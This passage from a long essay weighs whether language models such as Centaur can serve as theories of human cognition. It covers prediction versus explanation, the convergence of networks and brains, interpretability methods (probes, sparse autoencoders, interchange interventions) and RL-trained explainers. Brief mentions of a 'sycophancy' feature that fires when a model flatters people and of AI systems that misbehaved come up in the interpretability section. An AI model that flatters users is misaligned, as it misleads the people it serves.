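This seems a good answer to Craver. Evidence from response times, or from patients who have lost one ability and kept another, can support an analysis without showing where in the brain each part is. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) describes a mathematical explanation that she argues the mechanists' framework can't accommodate, even though it comes from neuroscience.

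### What would have happened otherwise

According to James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), as Craver summarises it, an explanation lets scientists work out how a system would behave under various circumstances and interventions. A deeper explanation covers a wider range of these. A barometer reading doesn't explain the rain, because forcing the needle to "fair" wouldn't stop it.

The Rescorla-Wagner learner counts as an explanation for some questions. Suppose a player values a slot machine at 0.8 when it stops paying out. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value falls below 0.5 after three losses (0.64, 0.51, 0.41). If a drug halved the learning rate, it would take five losses, and a researcher could test that prediction. But the model can't predict what would happen if the experimenter reworded the instructions, because the instructions are not one of its inputs.

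Centaur can at least give an answer to that question. It did well when Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, and badly when Liu and Ding added an instruction to press J every time. But it has no known setting that corresponds to a learning rate, so it can't predict the drug's effect.

For Woodward, explanation comes in degrees and depends on the question. An opaque model might explain how people's choices depend on the wording of a task, but not how they depend on how fast people learn. An explicit model with a worse fit might explain the effect of learning speed but not of wording. Either model's answers have to be right about people, and researchers can check this only by changing something and seeing what happens.

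### Putting prediction first

In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that psychology had focused too much on explanation and had produced intricate theories of mental mechanisms whose ability to predict behaviour was poor or unknown.

They blamed this partly on overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of the data. Suppose a researcher measures 20 traits in 50 people and uses them to explain how much each person gambles. Even if none of the traits is related to gambling, an ordinary regression will on average appear to explain 20/49, or about 41%, of the variation. That regression would be useless for predicting how much the next 50 people gamble. Yarkoni and Westfall recommended borrowing methods from machine learning, especially testing on held-out data.

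Their claim was about where psychologists should put their effort, and they expected better prediction to lead to better understanding eventually. They didn't define explanation as prediction. By their standard, Centaur is the better model for now, and an explicit model is worth keeping only if it predicts new data.

Ambridge and Blything (2024, cited in Suzuki and Sugawara) argue that language models are better linguistic theories than traditional ones because they better predict which uses of verbs people find acceptable. On this view, language may emerge from a vast number of interactions, like the behaviour of a financial market or an insect colony, so simplicity could be a weakness in a theory. Kodner and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view, comparing language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted well without explaining anything.

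But Ptolemy's model also failed as a predictor once astronomers had better instruments. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets doesn't allow. Strict enough tests of prediction can therefore rule out some of the faulty models that mechanists want to exclude. Namazova and colleagues found a serious fault in Centaur by letting it play on its own, without looking inside it.

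### Evidence that links the model to people

Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that a lack of evidence connecting a model to what scientists are studying hinders understanding more than the model's opacity does. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

One of her examples is a network that sorts photographs of skin into cancerous and harmless. Nobody can follow its calculations, but doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to disease, so the network can add to their understanding of that relationship. Another network, about equally opaque, predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its developers took its results as support for a theory about hormones before birth. That support was weak, since the network might have been picking up grooming or the style of the photographs.

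Under Sullivan's argument, Centaur could explain something if enough evidence connected it to people, and the Rescorla-Wagner learner would need the same kind of evidence. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* lists her with Cao and Yamins as people whose accounts allow neural networks to count as explanations.

However, her examples differ from cognitive models. The doctors use the network only as an instrument for finding out how moles are related to cancer, whereas a psychologist who offers Centaur as a theory claims that people go through steps similar to Centaur's. It is hard to gather evidence for that claim without knowing what Centaur's steps are, so opacity itself causes link uncertainty. Her argument works better for claims about what people's choices depend on, because researchers can test those without looking inside the model.

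### What language models show to be possible

Scientists can also learn from a model that doesn't resemble anything real. In 1971 Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, for example fewer than a third. The grid became sharply segregated. Schelling did not try to show that the grid was like a real city, but his model weakened the belief that segregated neighbourhoods must result from strong prejudice, because a mild preference was enough to segregate the grid.

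Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can provide counterexamples to claims about what is necessary or impossible. Many linguists have argued that children hear too little language to learn its grammar without strong inborn biases specific to language. If a network without such biases learns the grammar anyway, it is a counterexample, whether or not anybody knows how it does so.

Researchers need to know what text a network was trained on. They can't use a network trained on trillions of words to refute a claim about what a child can learn from fewer than 100 million. A model is also of little use for testing such claims if the company that made it keeps the training text secret. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained networks on 100 million words or fewer. Some performed about as well as Llama 2 on tests of grammar and understanding, but many of the best went through the same text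 hundreds or thousands of times.

The evidence so far is mixed. Ziv and colleagues (2025) found that many language models did badly on sentences such as "Which report did you file without reading?", in which "report" is the object of both verbs. Patterns found in no known human language were also often easier for the models to learn than those of real languages. Johnsen (2025) tested some of the same constructions on models further trained to follow instructions, and found that the models' judgments generally reflected hierarchical grammar.

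Suzuki and Sugawara say that people who want to replace linguistic theories with language models mistake a possible explanation for the actual one, and that people who dismiss language models wrongly see no value in anything short of an actual explanation. They place models on a continuum from possible to actual explanations, and think that training a language model on about as many words as a child encounters moves it towards the actual end. This may be too optimistic, because a network could learn from exactly the words a child hears and still use a different procedure from the child's. An explicit cognitive model that offers only a possible explanation has an advantage over such a network, because it specifies a procedure that researchers can look for in people.

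### Do hard problems force similar solutions?

If systems that solved the same problem tended to solve it in the same way, a language model's success would itself be evidence about how people think. Cao and Yamins make this argument in a companion paper. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. They count one task as harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. A huge variety of networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into 1,000 categories, so those that can are more likely to be alike.

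Cao and Yamins draw their evidence from vision. When researchers trained networks to sort photographs, without using any brain data, the networks' internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys. It was a better predictor than the activity of untrained networks, and better than an idealised model with perfect knowledge of what was in each picture. Cao and Yamins think this would be close to a miracle if the networks and the brains had nothing important in common.

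Cao and Yamins explain why the visual system is as it is by arguing that any system that does the same job under similar constraints has to be roughly like it. This kind of explanation doesn't require anyone to state the procedure the system follows. They see no good reason to expect a short formula for either a brain or a network, since each is the product of a long process of optimisation.

Cao and Yamins also describe the limits of the argument. They call the principle a tautology, and it doesn't show which tasks are hard enough. Evolution may have produced one of several possible solutions by accident, in which case a network might well find a different one. They advise against studying simplified tasks, because too many different systems can do them. If they are right, choosing between two slot machines is a poor task for testing convergence, as are many other laboratory tasks in psychology.

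*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the principle. It considers two networks that match weakly at some layer, so that weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's, but the individual units may differ. For example, one network might have units for x and y, and the other for x + y and x − y. Many networks then replace any negative number with zero. If x is 1, the first network is left with 1 and 0 whether y is −2 or −3, but the second has 0 and 3 in one case and 0 and 4 in the other. No formula can therefore convert the first network's activity into the second's. For the networks to match both before and after this step, the units that matter to the task must match one for one, apart from their scale. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80 must match.

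Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if two networks' final layers match and neither network has redundant units, their earlier layers also match, except in vanishingly rare cases. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is probably inevitable for sufficiently hard tasks.

But they leave open whether brains meet the theorem's conditions. A brain with spare neurons to protect against damage might not. The theorem also applies only to systems whose final outputs already match closely, and the outputs of a network that can recall 256 digits don't match those of a person who can recall seven. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) raises the separate concern that patterns of alignment across brain regions expose the limits of such models.

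### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) rejects applying this argument to language. He imagines two aliens who come to Earth, read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours. He thinks people who expect language models to work like us are relying on an "argument from amazingness", the idea that anything that does something so human so well must do it in a human way.

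Sharks and dolphins both catch prey in the sea, but sharks find it by detecting electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Resnik gives a similar example from computing. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. One program builds the sequence from the start, while another starts from the number wanted and repeatedly breaks each number into the two before it. To find the tenth number, 55, the first program needs 8 additions and the simplest version of the second needs 54.

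Resnik also doubts that findings about vision carry over to language, which he thinks is hard partly because it consists of several very different problems. He notes that medical researchers study tumours in mice and influenza in ferrets because they already know that mice share relevant cancer pathways with people and that ferrets have lungs similar to ours. Researchers don't have comparable evidence about language models. Resnik would use language models as tools, for example to supply explicit models with word probabilities or knowledge of the world.

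Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised the division of language into separate problems, and that much evidence suggests people process sound, grammar and meaning together. They accept that researchers still have to establish whether language models and people converge on similar mechanisms. But they would study the models either way, as alien minds, in what they call "cognitive xenobiology". They compare this to dolphin scientists getting sharks to examine. The scientists would learn which of their assumptions about catching prey were wrong, and whether the dolphin and shark mechanisms match at some more abstract level.

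This is a good reason to study language models but a weak reason to treat them as models of people. A dolphin scientist who examines a shark learns another way an animal can find fish, which is how-possibly knowledge. The scientist still has to examine dolphins to find out whether they do anything similar. Resnik could agree with this and still call language models tools.

### Patterns without a matching mechanism

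Futrell and Mahowald also defend explicit theories of grammar, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. A common illustration is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without calculating the state of any cell, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will move 100 squares in 400 steps. Gliders aren't part of the rules, but Dennett considers the pattern real because it supports such predictions.

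Ladyman and Nefdt object that the Game of Life is a poor comparison for language, because its simple rules produce complicated patterns. Futrell and Mahowald see grammar as a fairly simple description of something messy, and they prefer to compare it to beliefs. Most people believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, although they have never thought about it, so probably nothing in their heads corresponds to that belief. Knowing what people believe still helps predict what they will do. In the same way, a rule of grammar could be real and explanatory even if no circuit in a brain or a network carried it out. Millière is more hopeful than Futrell and Mahowald that researchers will discover exactly which algorithms language models use.

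If Futrell and Mahowald are right, an explicit theory can explain without meeting Kaplan and Craver's requirement, and researchers can also look for the patterns the theory describes in an opaque network. But Ptolemy's circles also supported good predictions, which is a problem for this view. Defenders of real patterns could answer that a real pattern should also hold under new conditions and interventions, but that requirement is close to Woodward's test.

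### Could there be no short explanation?

Futrell and Mahowald describe a more pessimistic view among AI researchers, that complex cognition is too complicated for any theory people can understand. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) write that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. On this view, an accurate but opaque model may be the best science can do, and an explicit model is at most a useful simplification.

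Research on vision gives this view some support. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, and a short equation, the Gabor wavelet, approximately describes their responses. Cao and Yamins report that neural networks now predict those responses substantially better, but nobody has an equally short description of the networks.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the opposite assumption, that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise. It calls this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and treats it as a conjecture. Hinton's argument doesn't refute it, because the rules for recognising pedestrians that engineers failed to write down may be hard to invent but still exist to be discovered. One boy's arithmetic looked random to his teacher until Brown and colleagues found the single rule behind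 it. However, LeGris and colleagues found no short program for about half of the errors people made in grid puzzles.

Craver thinks explanations should describe mechanisms, but he accepts that a complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings". A useful explanation leaves out details that make no difference to the question being asked. The pessimist may therefore be right that we can't understand a whole mind, but we may still be able to explain how a child subtracts.

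### Disagreements about the aims of science

Few people in this debate think that a model explains human thought merely because it fits the available data. Even Yarkoni and Westfall, who put prediction first, wanted models tested on new data. Being explicit doesn't make a model an explanation either, as Hodgkin and Huxley said of their own equations. Explicit and opaque models both need evidence that connects them to people, though an explicit model makes it easier to see what evidence to look for.

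Researchers also broadly agree that an opaque model can contribute to an explanation without being one. It can show what is possible, or how much of people's behaviour is predictable. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) recommends that neuroscientists use opaque models to inform interpretable ones, which should remain the main basis for explanation and criticism.

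Some of the remaining disagreements are factual. Experiments can show whether networks and brains converge, and whether people have the simpler capacities that an analysis attributes to them. Others are about what science is for. Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* that the understanding a model provides trades off against its predictive accuracy. If so, scientists must sometimes choose between them. Even if they agree on every fact about two models, a clinic that wants to know which patients will stop taking their medicine has good reason to choose the more accurate one, while a psychologist who wants to know why patients stop may accept a worse fit.

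What counts as understanding may vary between sciences. According to *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026), physicists can look for understanding in fundamental theories, whereas neuroscience has no such theories and relies on many kinds of model that often don't reduce to one another. Psychology seems closer to neuroscience in this respect, so a single standard may not suit all its models.

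Better models could narrow the dispute about aims. Craver's practical argument for seeking mechanisms is that knowing them gives people more control. If an opaque model reliably predicted how drugs, injuries and new instructions would change people's choices, that argument would be much weaker, and the main remaining reason to want a mechanism would be to understand. Centaur is far from predicting such changes reliably, since it adapts only weakly when a slot machine stops paying out.

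## Can a language model be opened far enough to serve as a theory?

Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for planning, but they had not looked for planning inside it. A defender of language models can reply that somebody should look, because Centaur may not stay opaque. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the goal of interpretability research to a highly precise MRI scan of an AI model, and wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track.

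If researchers reached that goal, their description of the network's procedure, in terms people could follow, would itself be an explicit model. Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that mechanistic interpretability already builds cognitive models of language models. In their view, a good cognitive model must reproduce behaviour and correspond to internal parts that researchers can change. The edited programs that LeGris and colleagues fitted to language models' puzzle errors meet the first condition but not the second. A description that met both would be a theory of the network, and researchers would still have to find out whether it was true of people.

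### Finding information with a probe

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

A probe is a small model, often a linear regression, that predicts something from these activations. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Centaur tracks how good each slot machine is. The psychologist runs Centaur on many sessions and records its activations just before each choice. The psychologist then calculates the value that a Rescorla-Wagner learner would give each machine in the same sessions, and fits a regression that predicts those values from the activations. If the regression also predicts the values accurately in new sessions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read out. *Mechanistic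 Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites studies that used probes to predict longitude, latitude and historical period from Llama 2's activations.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The learner's values depend mostly on recent rewards, so the probe might succeed because Centaur stores recent rewards, even if it never combines them into a value. A powerful probe could also compute the value itself. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and sometimes try the same probe on a network with random weights to see how much the probe can achieve alone.

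The regression from Centaur's internal states to brain scans has a similar weakness. As Orr and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what the components of those states represent.

### Separating overlapping features

Probes find only the features researchers think to look for, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features without researchers specifying them in advance. Researchers developed it for language models because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

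The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) sets out its two steps:

features = f(encoder weights × activations + constants)

rebuilt activations = decoder weights × features + constants

The list of features is usually much longer than the list of activations. Training pushes most features to zero for any given token, and pushes the rebuilt activations to match the originals. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. To test a feature's effect, they can set it to zero or increase it and see how the model's output changes.

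In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for text mentioning it in various languages. Its strongest activations occurred only for that bridge, which suggests it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general, a possibility Beckmann and Queloz raise. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the feature, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge and named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

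Few features have been tested so thoroughly. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that just under half of the units in that study seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. Some labels are also ambiguous in a way that matters to psychologists. A "sycophancy" unit that is active whenever the model flatters someone might represent the concept of flattery, represent the goal of flattering, or just accompany flattering text.

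Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Beckmann and Queloz list other faults, such as features that fail outside the data used to find them, but note that researchers have proposed remedies.

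The most suggestive result for the slot-machine task may come from "Sparse autoencoders reveal temporal difference learning in large language models", a conference paper listed in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Temporal difference learning extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule to sequences of events, and it also relies on prediction errors. If Centaur had a feature for prediction error, a researcher could halve it and see whether Centaur took longer to respond to a change in payouts, as a learner with a lower learning rate would.

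### Swapping one state for another

Ku and colleagues place sparse autoencoders at Marr's implementation level, alongside neuroscientists' recordings of single neurons. To make claims about the algorithm, researchers need a hypothesis about its steps and a way to test that hypothesis. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides the mathematical theory behind one such test, the interchange intervention, and warns that without such discipline researchers may tell "just-so" stories about a network.

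Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and stores the partial sum in a particular group of units. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, where the partial sum should be 3, and then on 4 + 5 + 6, where it should be 9. The researcher then runs 1 + 2 + 3 again, but partway through replaces the activations of those units with the ones from 4 + 5 + 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3, and its answer changes from 6 to 12.

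An answer of 12 would also fit other hypotheses. Each number in the second problem is three more than its counterpart in the first, so swapping in any two of them adds six. A better choice of numbers would distinguish between these hypotheses.

| What the units store | Answer after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer after a swap from 4 + 7 + 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 |
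| First + second | 12 | 14 |
| First + third | 12 | 26 |
| Second + third | 12 | 28 |
| All three | 15 | 31 |

Even a result of 14 would not prove that the units hold the sum of 4 and 7, because they might hold the two numbers separately for the network to add later. But unlike a probe, the test provides evidence that the network uses the information.

Real networks rarely reserve a group of units for one quantity, so researchers often look for a direction in the activations instead. In distributed alignment search, they leave the network's weights alone and train only the direction, so that swapping the part of the state that lies along it has the predicted effect. The rule is

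new state = base state + (source score − base score) × direction

where a state's score is how far it extends along the direction. With only two units, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the base state is (2, 1) and the source state is (1, 3). The base score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and the source score is 3, so the new state is (2.6, 1.8). Its score is now 3, and everything at right angles to the direction is unchanged.

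### One mechanism for several constructions

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses this method to test an old idea, held by many linguistic theories, that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share a structure despite looking different. The shared structure links a filler to a gap. In "I know who the man liked", the filler is "who", which is the object of "liked" although it comes earlier, and the gap is the empty place after "liked".

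The experiment used pairs of sentences such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". The researchers trained a direction so that swapping it from the first sentence into the second made the network predict a full stop instead of "him". They then tried the same direction on a different construction, for example to make the network treat "It was clear that the man liked" as if it were "It was the boy that the man liked".

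They did this for seven constructions with Pythia, a family of open models, in versions with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. Each training set had 200 sentences and their paired versions, and they trained a direction at every layer and every word position from the filler onwards. They tested the smallest model on 400 sentences per construction and the larger ones on 96. They measured how much a swap raised the odds of the source sentence's continuation over the original one. For example, if a full stop went from a tenth as likely as "him" to five times as likely, the odds would have risen fiftyfold.

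Two control tasks tested whether the directions were specific to filler-gap sentences. One was agreement between a subject and a distant verb ("is" or "are"). The other used verbs such as "ran" and "liked", where the network should also predict a full stop after the first and "him" after the second. A direction that only made full stops more likely would have worked on this control too. In single-clause sentences, directions learned from filler-gap constructions had significantly larger effects on other filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every word position. The results were similar in all three sizes of model.

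This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than behaviour alone could provide. Earlier behavioural studies had mixed results. In one by Howitt and colleagues, cited by Boguraev and colleagues, networks trained on particular filler-gap constructions generalised little to others.

The experiment also showed patterns that standard theories don't predict. Transfer was stronger when both fillers were animate or both inanimate ("who" or "what"), although animacy isn't part of the usual account of the structure. Common constructions tended to be better sources of transfer, and rare ones tended to benefit more from it. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a network gets enough examples of common constructions to learn robust mechanisms for them, and reuses those mechanisms for rare ones. But relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred little to the others, and topicalisation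 ("Actually, the boy the man liked") benefited little despite being rare. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how different these constructions are from the rest. That is plausible, but seven constructions are too few to test it well.

Directions from single-clause sentences also transferred unevenly to sentences with two clauses. They worked on the opening words, worked poorly around the first verb, and partly recovered by the second verb. Nothing before the first verb indicated that a second clause was coming. All the sentences were in English and came from templates, so the mechanism may look different in ordinary text.

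### When the analysis supplies the structure

An interchange intervention can produce the predicted answer even when the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adding 1, 2 and 3 sums the first two numbers before adding the third, but the network actually keeps all three in separate units and adds them in one step. An analyst can still redescribe its state as the sum of the first two numbers, the second number and the third number, which are 3, 2 and 3. The analyst changes the sum to 9 and translates the description back into activations. Since the second number is still 2, the first number becomes 7. The network then adds 7, 2 and 3 and answers 12, as the hypothesis predicted, but the partial sum existed only in the analyst's description.

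A simple translation is enough here because the task is only addition. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an analyst can map any neural network to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. The analyst would then learn nothing about the network from a successful match.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, on the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. But a linear analysis could miss any features stored another way. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers who drop the restriction have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. Brown and VanLehn faced a similar problem with children's subtraction, where a flexible enough language for describing bugs could reproduce almost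 any error.

This objection applies less to the filler-gap study than to most others. The study used only one direction at a time, and that direction had to work on constructions outside its training data while having much less effect on the controls. The result supports the claim that the constructions share a representation in the network. It doesn't show the steps by which the network builds that representation or finds the gap.

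### How much can researchers describe?

The case that opacity is temporary has become stronger in one respect. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks were never as tangled as superposition suggested. In 2023, the median neuron in one study of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of its neurons' roles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many of a neuron's seemingly unrelated responses can be explained by how it developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

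Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, though the neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also compare each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original to find which ones produce the new behaviour. The same comparison between Centaur and Llama could show what Centaur learned from ten million human choices.

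Even a complete list of what every neuron responds to would leave out how the neurons work together. Beckmann and Queloz describe "parallel mechanisms", in which a network handles the same task in several ways at once. A correct account of one mechanism would then only partly explain how the network does the task, and disabling that mechanism might change little because the others would still produce the answer.

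A newer approach translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training and revealed, for example, facts about a user that the model had inferred from context. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A psychologist given a description such as "this participant prefers machine B" would also still need to find out how the network had inferred the preference.

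Two leading research groups have given up full explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the team also needed to investigate incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved.

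These decisions are evidence that full explanation is not close. They are weaker evidence that it is impossible, because both teams also had urgent practical reasons to change course. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing and cites progress in finding simpler circuits that match what networks do. In their July 2026 review, *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann still judge that existing methods fall far short of explaining everything language models do.

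Psychologists may not need to explain the whole network. A theory of how people choose between slot machines would need only the part of Centaur that handles those choices, and the filler-gap study shows that researchers can test a claim about one part while most of the network remains unexplained. The safety teams' new priorities could still slow this work, because a monitor that gives the right warning often enough can be useful without identifying the steps that a theory has to specify.

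### How clean will the answers be?

The philosopher Raphaël Millière is optimistic about finding those steps. Futrell and Mahowald report that, in a commentary on their work, he thinks they undersell what mechanistic interpretability could contribute and expects it to let researchers test in unprecedented detail which algorithms networks learn for solving linguistic tasks.

Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for the research but doubt that it will identify one algorithm as the real one. Networks spread their computations over many units, so nobody is likely to find a circuit that exactly matches a textbook linguistic rule. Interpretability results are also hard to interpret, as the proof by Sutter and colleagues shows. Futrell and Mahowald expect to have to accept "shades of gray". They point out that brains are distributed and approximate too, so anyone who credits a system with grammar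 only if it contains an exact circuit for each rule would have to deny that people have grammar.

The filler-gap results could support either side. Imperfect transfer might mean that the network applies one rule noisily, or that it uses several overlapping mechanisms instead. Boguraev and colleagues, who include Mahowald, add that the categories may also be fuzzy in people, which their findings can't settle.

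An approximate description can still be a good theory if researchers state where it fails. *Causal Abstraction* compares networks to the weather, in which many small variables interact. Forecasters make useful predictions by tracking areas of high pressure, without following each parcel of air. The equivalent for a network would be a rule that predicts the result of most swaps, and some account of the exceptions. Millière's hope seems more realistic for narrow tasks with few possible procedures, such as adding three numbers, than for English grammar.

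### From the network to people

If researchers found signs of planning in Centaur, they could test for it in the two-step task. They could start with a session in which the first spaceship usually flies to the red planet and the participant has just found treasure there. They could then replace the part of Centaur's state that seems to hold the ships' routes with the same part from a session in which the first ship usually flies to the blue planet. If Centaur uses the routes to plan, it should now predict that the participant will choose the second ship. If it relies on habits in the sequence of choices, its prediction should not change.

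A positive result would correct Da Pelo and colleagues' verdict on Centaur, but it wouldn't show how people make their choices. The network might contain one procedure that plans, another that repeats successful choices, and a third that identifies the kind of participant whose choices it is predicting. People playing the game don't need the third. Agreement with the human data in Psych-101 couldn't show which of these procedures people also use, because Centaur was trained on those data.

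Researchers therefore need an experiment on people whose outcome depends on the mechanism they found in the network. Boguraev and colleagues point towards one when they compare their animacy result to the lexical boost in human priming. In priming, people process or produce a sentence structure more easily after encountering it in an earlier sentence, and the effect is stronger when the two sentences share a word.

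Participants could read a question such as "I wonder who the man liked", followed by a rarer construction such as "Who the woman admired was the boy". On other trials, the first sentence would be "I wonder if the man liked him", which has no gap. If people use the same mechanism for both constructions, they should read the second sentence faster after the question with the gap. But many linguistic theories already predict this effect, so finding it would provide little support for the network's mechanism in particular.

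The network's less expected patterns would make a better test. Priming should be stronger when both fillers are animate, and weaker between a one-clause sentence and a two-clause sentence. It should also be stronger from common constructions to rare ones than from rare ones to common ones. The last prediction is risky, because many priming experiments have found that rarer structures prime more strongly. Researchers would have to state in advance how transfer between activations relates to priming in people, since otherwise they could explain away either result.

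They would also need to compare these predictions with the network's own surprisal. If surprisal predicted the reading times equally well, there would be no reason to attribute the internal mechanism to people. If the mechanism correctly predicted differences in people's reading times that surprisal missed, it would become a serious candidate for a theory of reading. This is the kind of evidence Resnik and Nair and Phillips ask for when they warn against inferring shared steps from shared behaviour, and the convergence argument can't replace it.

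Brain recordings could narrow the possibilities further. Researchers could train a decoder to tell from brain activity whether a question contains a filler waiting for its gap, then try the same decoder on clefts. Success would suggest that the brain also represents the two constructions similarly. But the decoder is a probe, so it couldn't show that readers use the representation. Nobody can yet swap a state from one sentence to another in a human brain, but temporarily disrupting the relevant region with magnetic stimulation would be a cruder causal test. If the constructions share a mechanism, the disruption should impair comprehension of both much more than comprehension of similarly long sentences without a gap.

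## Can a language model explain human decisions in words?

Working out a network's procedure from its activations is slow, and researchers have managed it only for small parts of what networks do. Some have tried the more direct approach of training a language model to write a reason for each prediction. Many recent models already write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. If a model predicted people's choices accurately and its traces gave the real reasons for those choices, it would be as accurate as an opaque model and as readable as an explicit one.

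### Rewarding a model for good predictions

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to explain people's choices between gambles. They used choices13k, the largest available collection of such choices. In one problem, people choose between $27 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble is worth more on average ($31.70) but usually pays $2 less. For each problem, the model had to predict what percentage of people chose each option. The researchers trained it on 13,102 problems and kept 1,462 for testing.

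They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, and trained it with low-rank adapters, as Binz and colleagues had done for Centaur. The prompt told the model to act as a psychological theorist, reason step by step, and then give the two percentages. For each problem it wrote 12 answers, and each answer earned a reward of

1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

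Suppose 70% of people chose B. A prediction of 60% earns a reward of 0.9, and a prediction of 30% earns 0.6. If the 12 answers earn 0.75 on average, the training algorithm makes the text of the 60% answer more likely and the text of the 30% answer less likely. This is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward instead of by example. Answers also earned a bonus for giving the percentages in the right format after the reasoning. Nobody labelled the reasons as correct or incorrect, so the reward favoured a reason only if a good prediction followed it.

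For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to give the percentages without any reasoning, once by ordinary fine-tuning and once by Centaur's method. They also quoted results for two earlier models, which take the payouts and probabilities as numbers. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
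| Qwen with reasoning, before training | 0.0694 | 26 points |
| Qwen with reasoning, trained by reward | 0.0148 | 12 points |
| Qwen without reasoning, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12 points |
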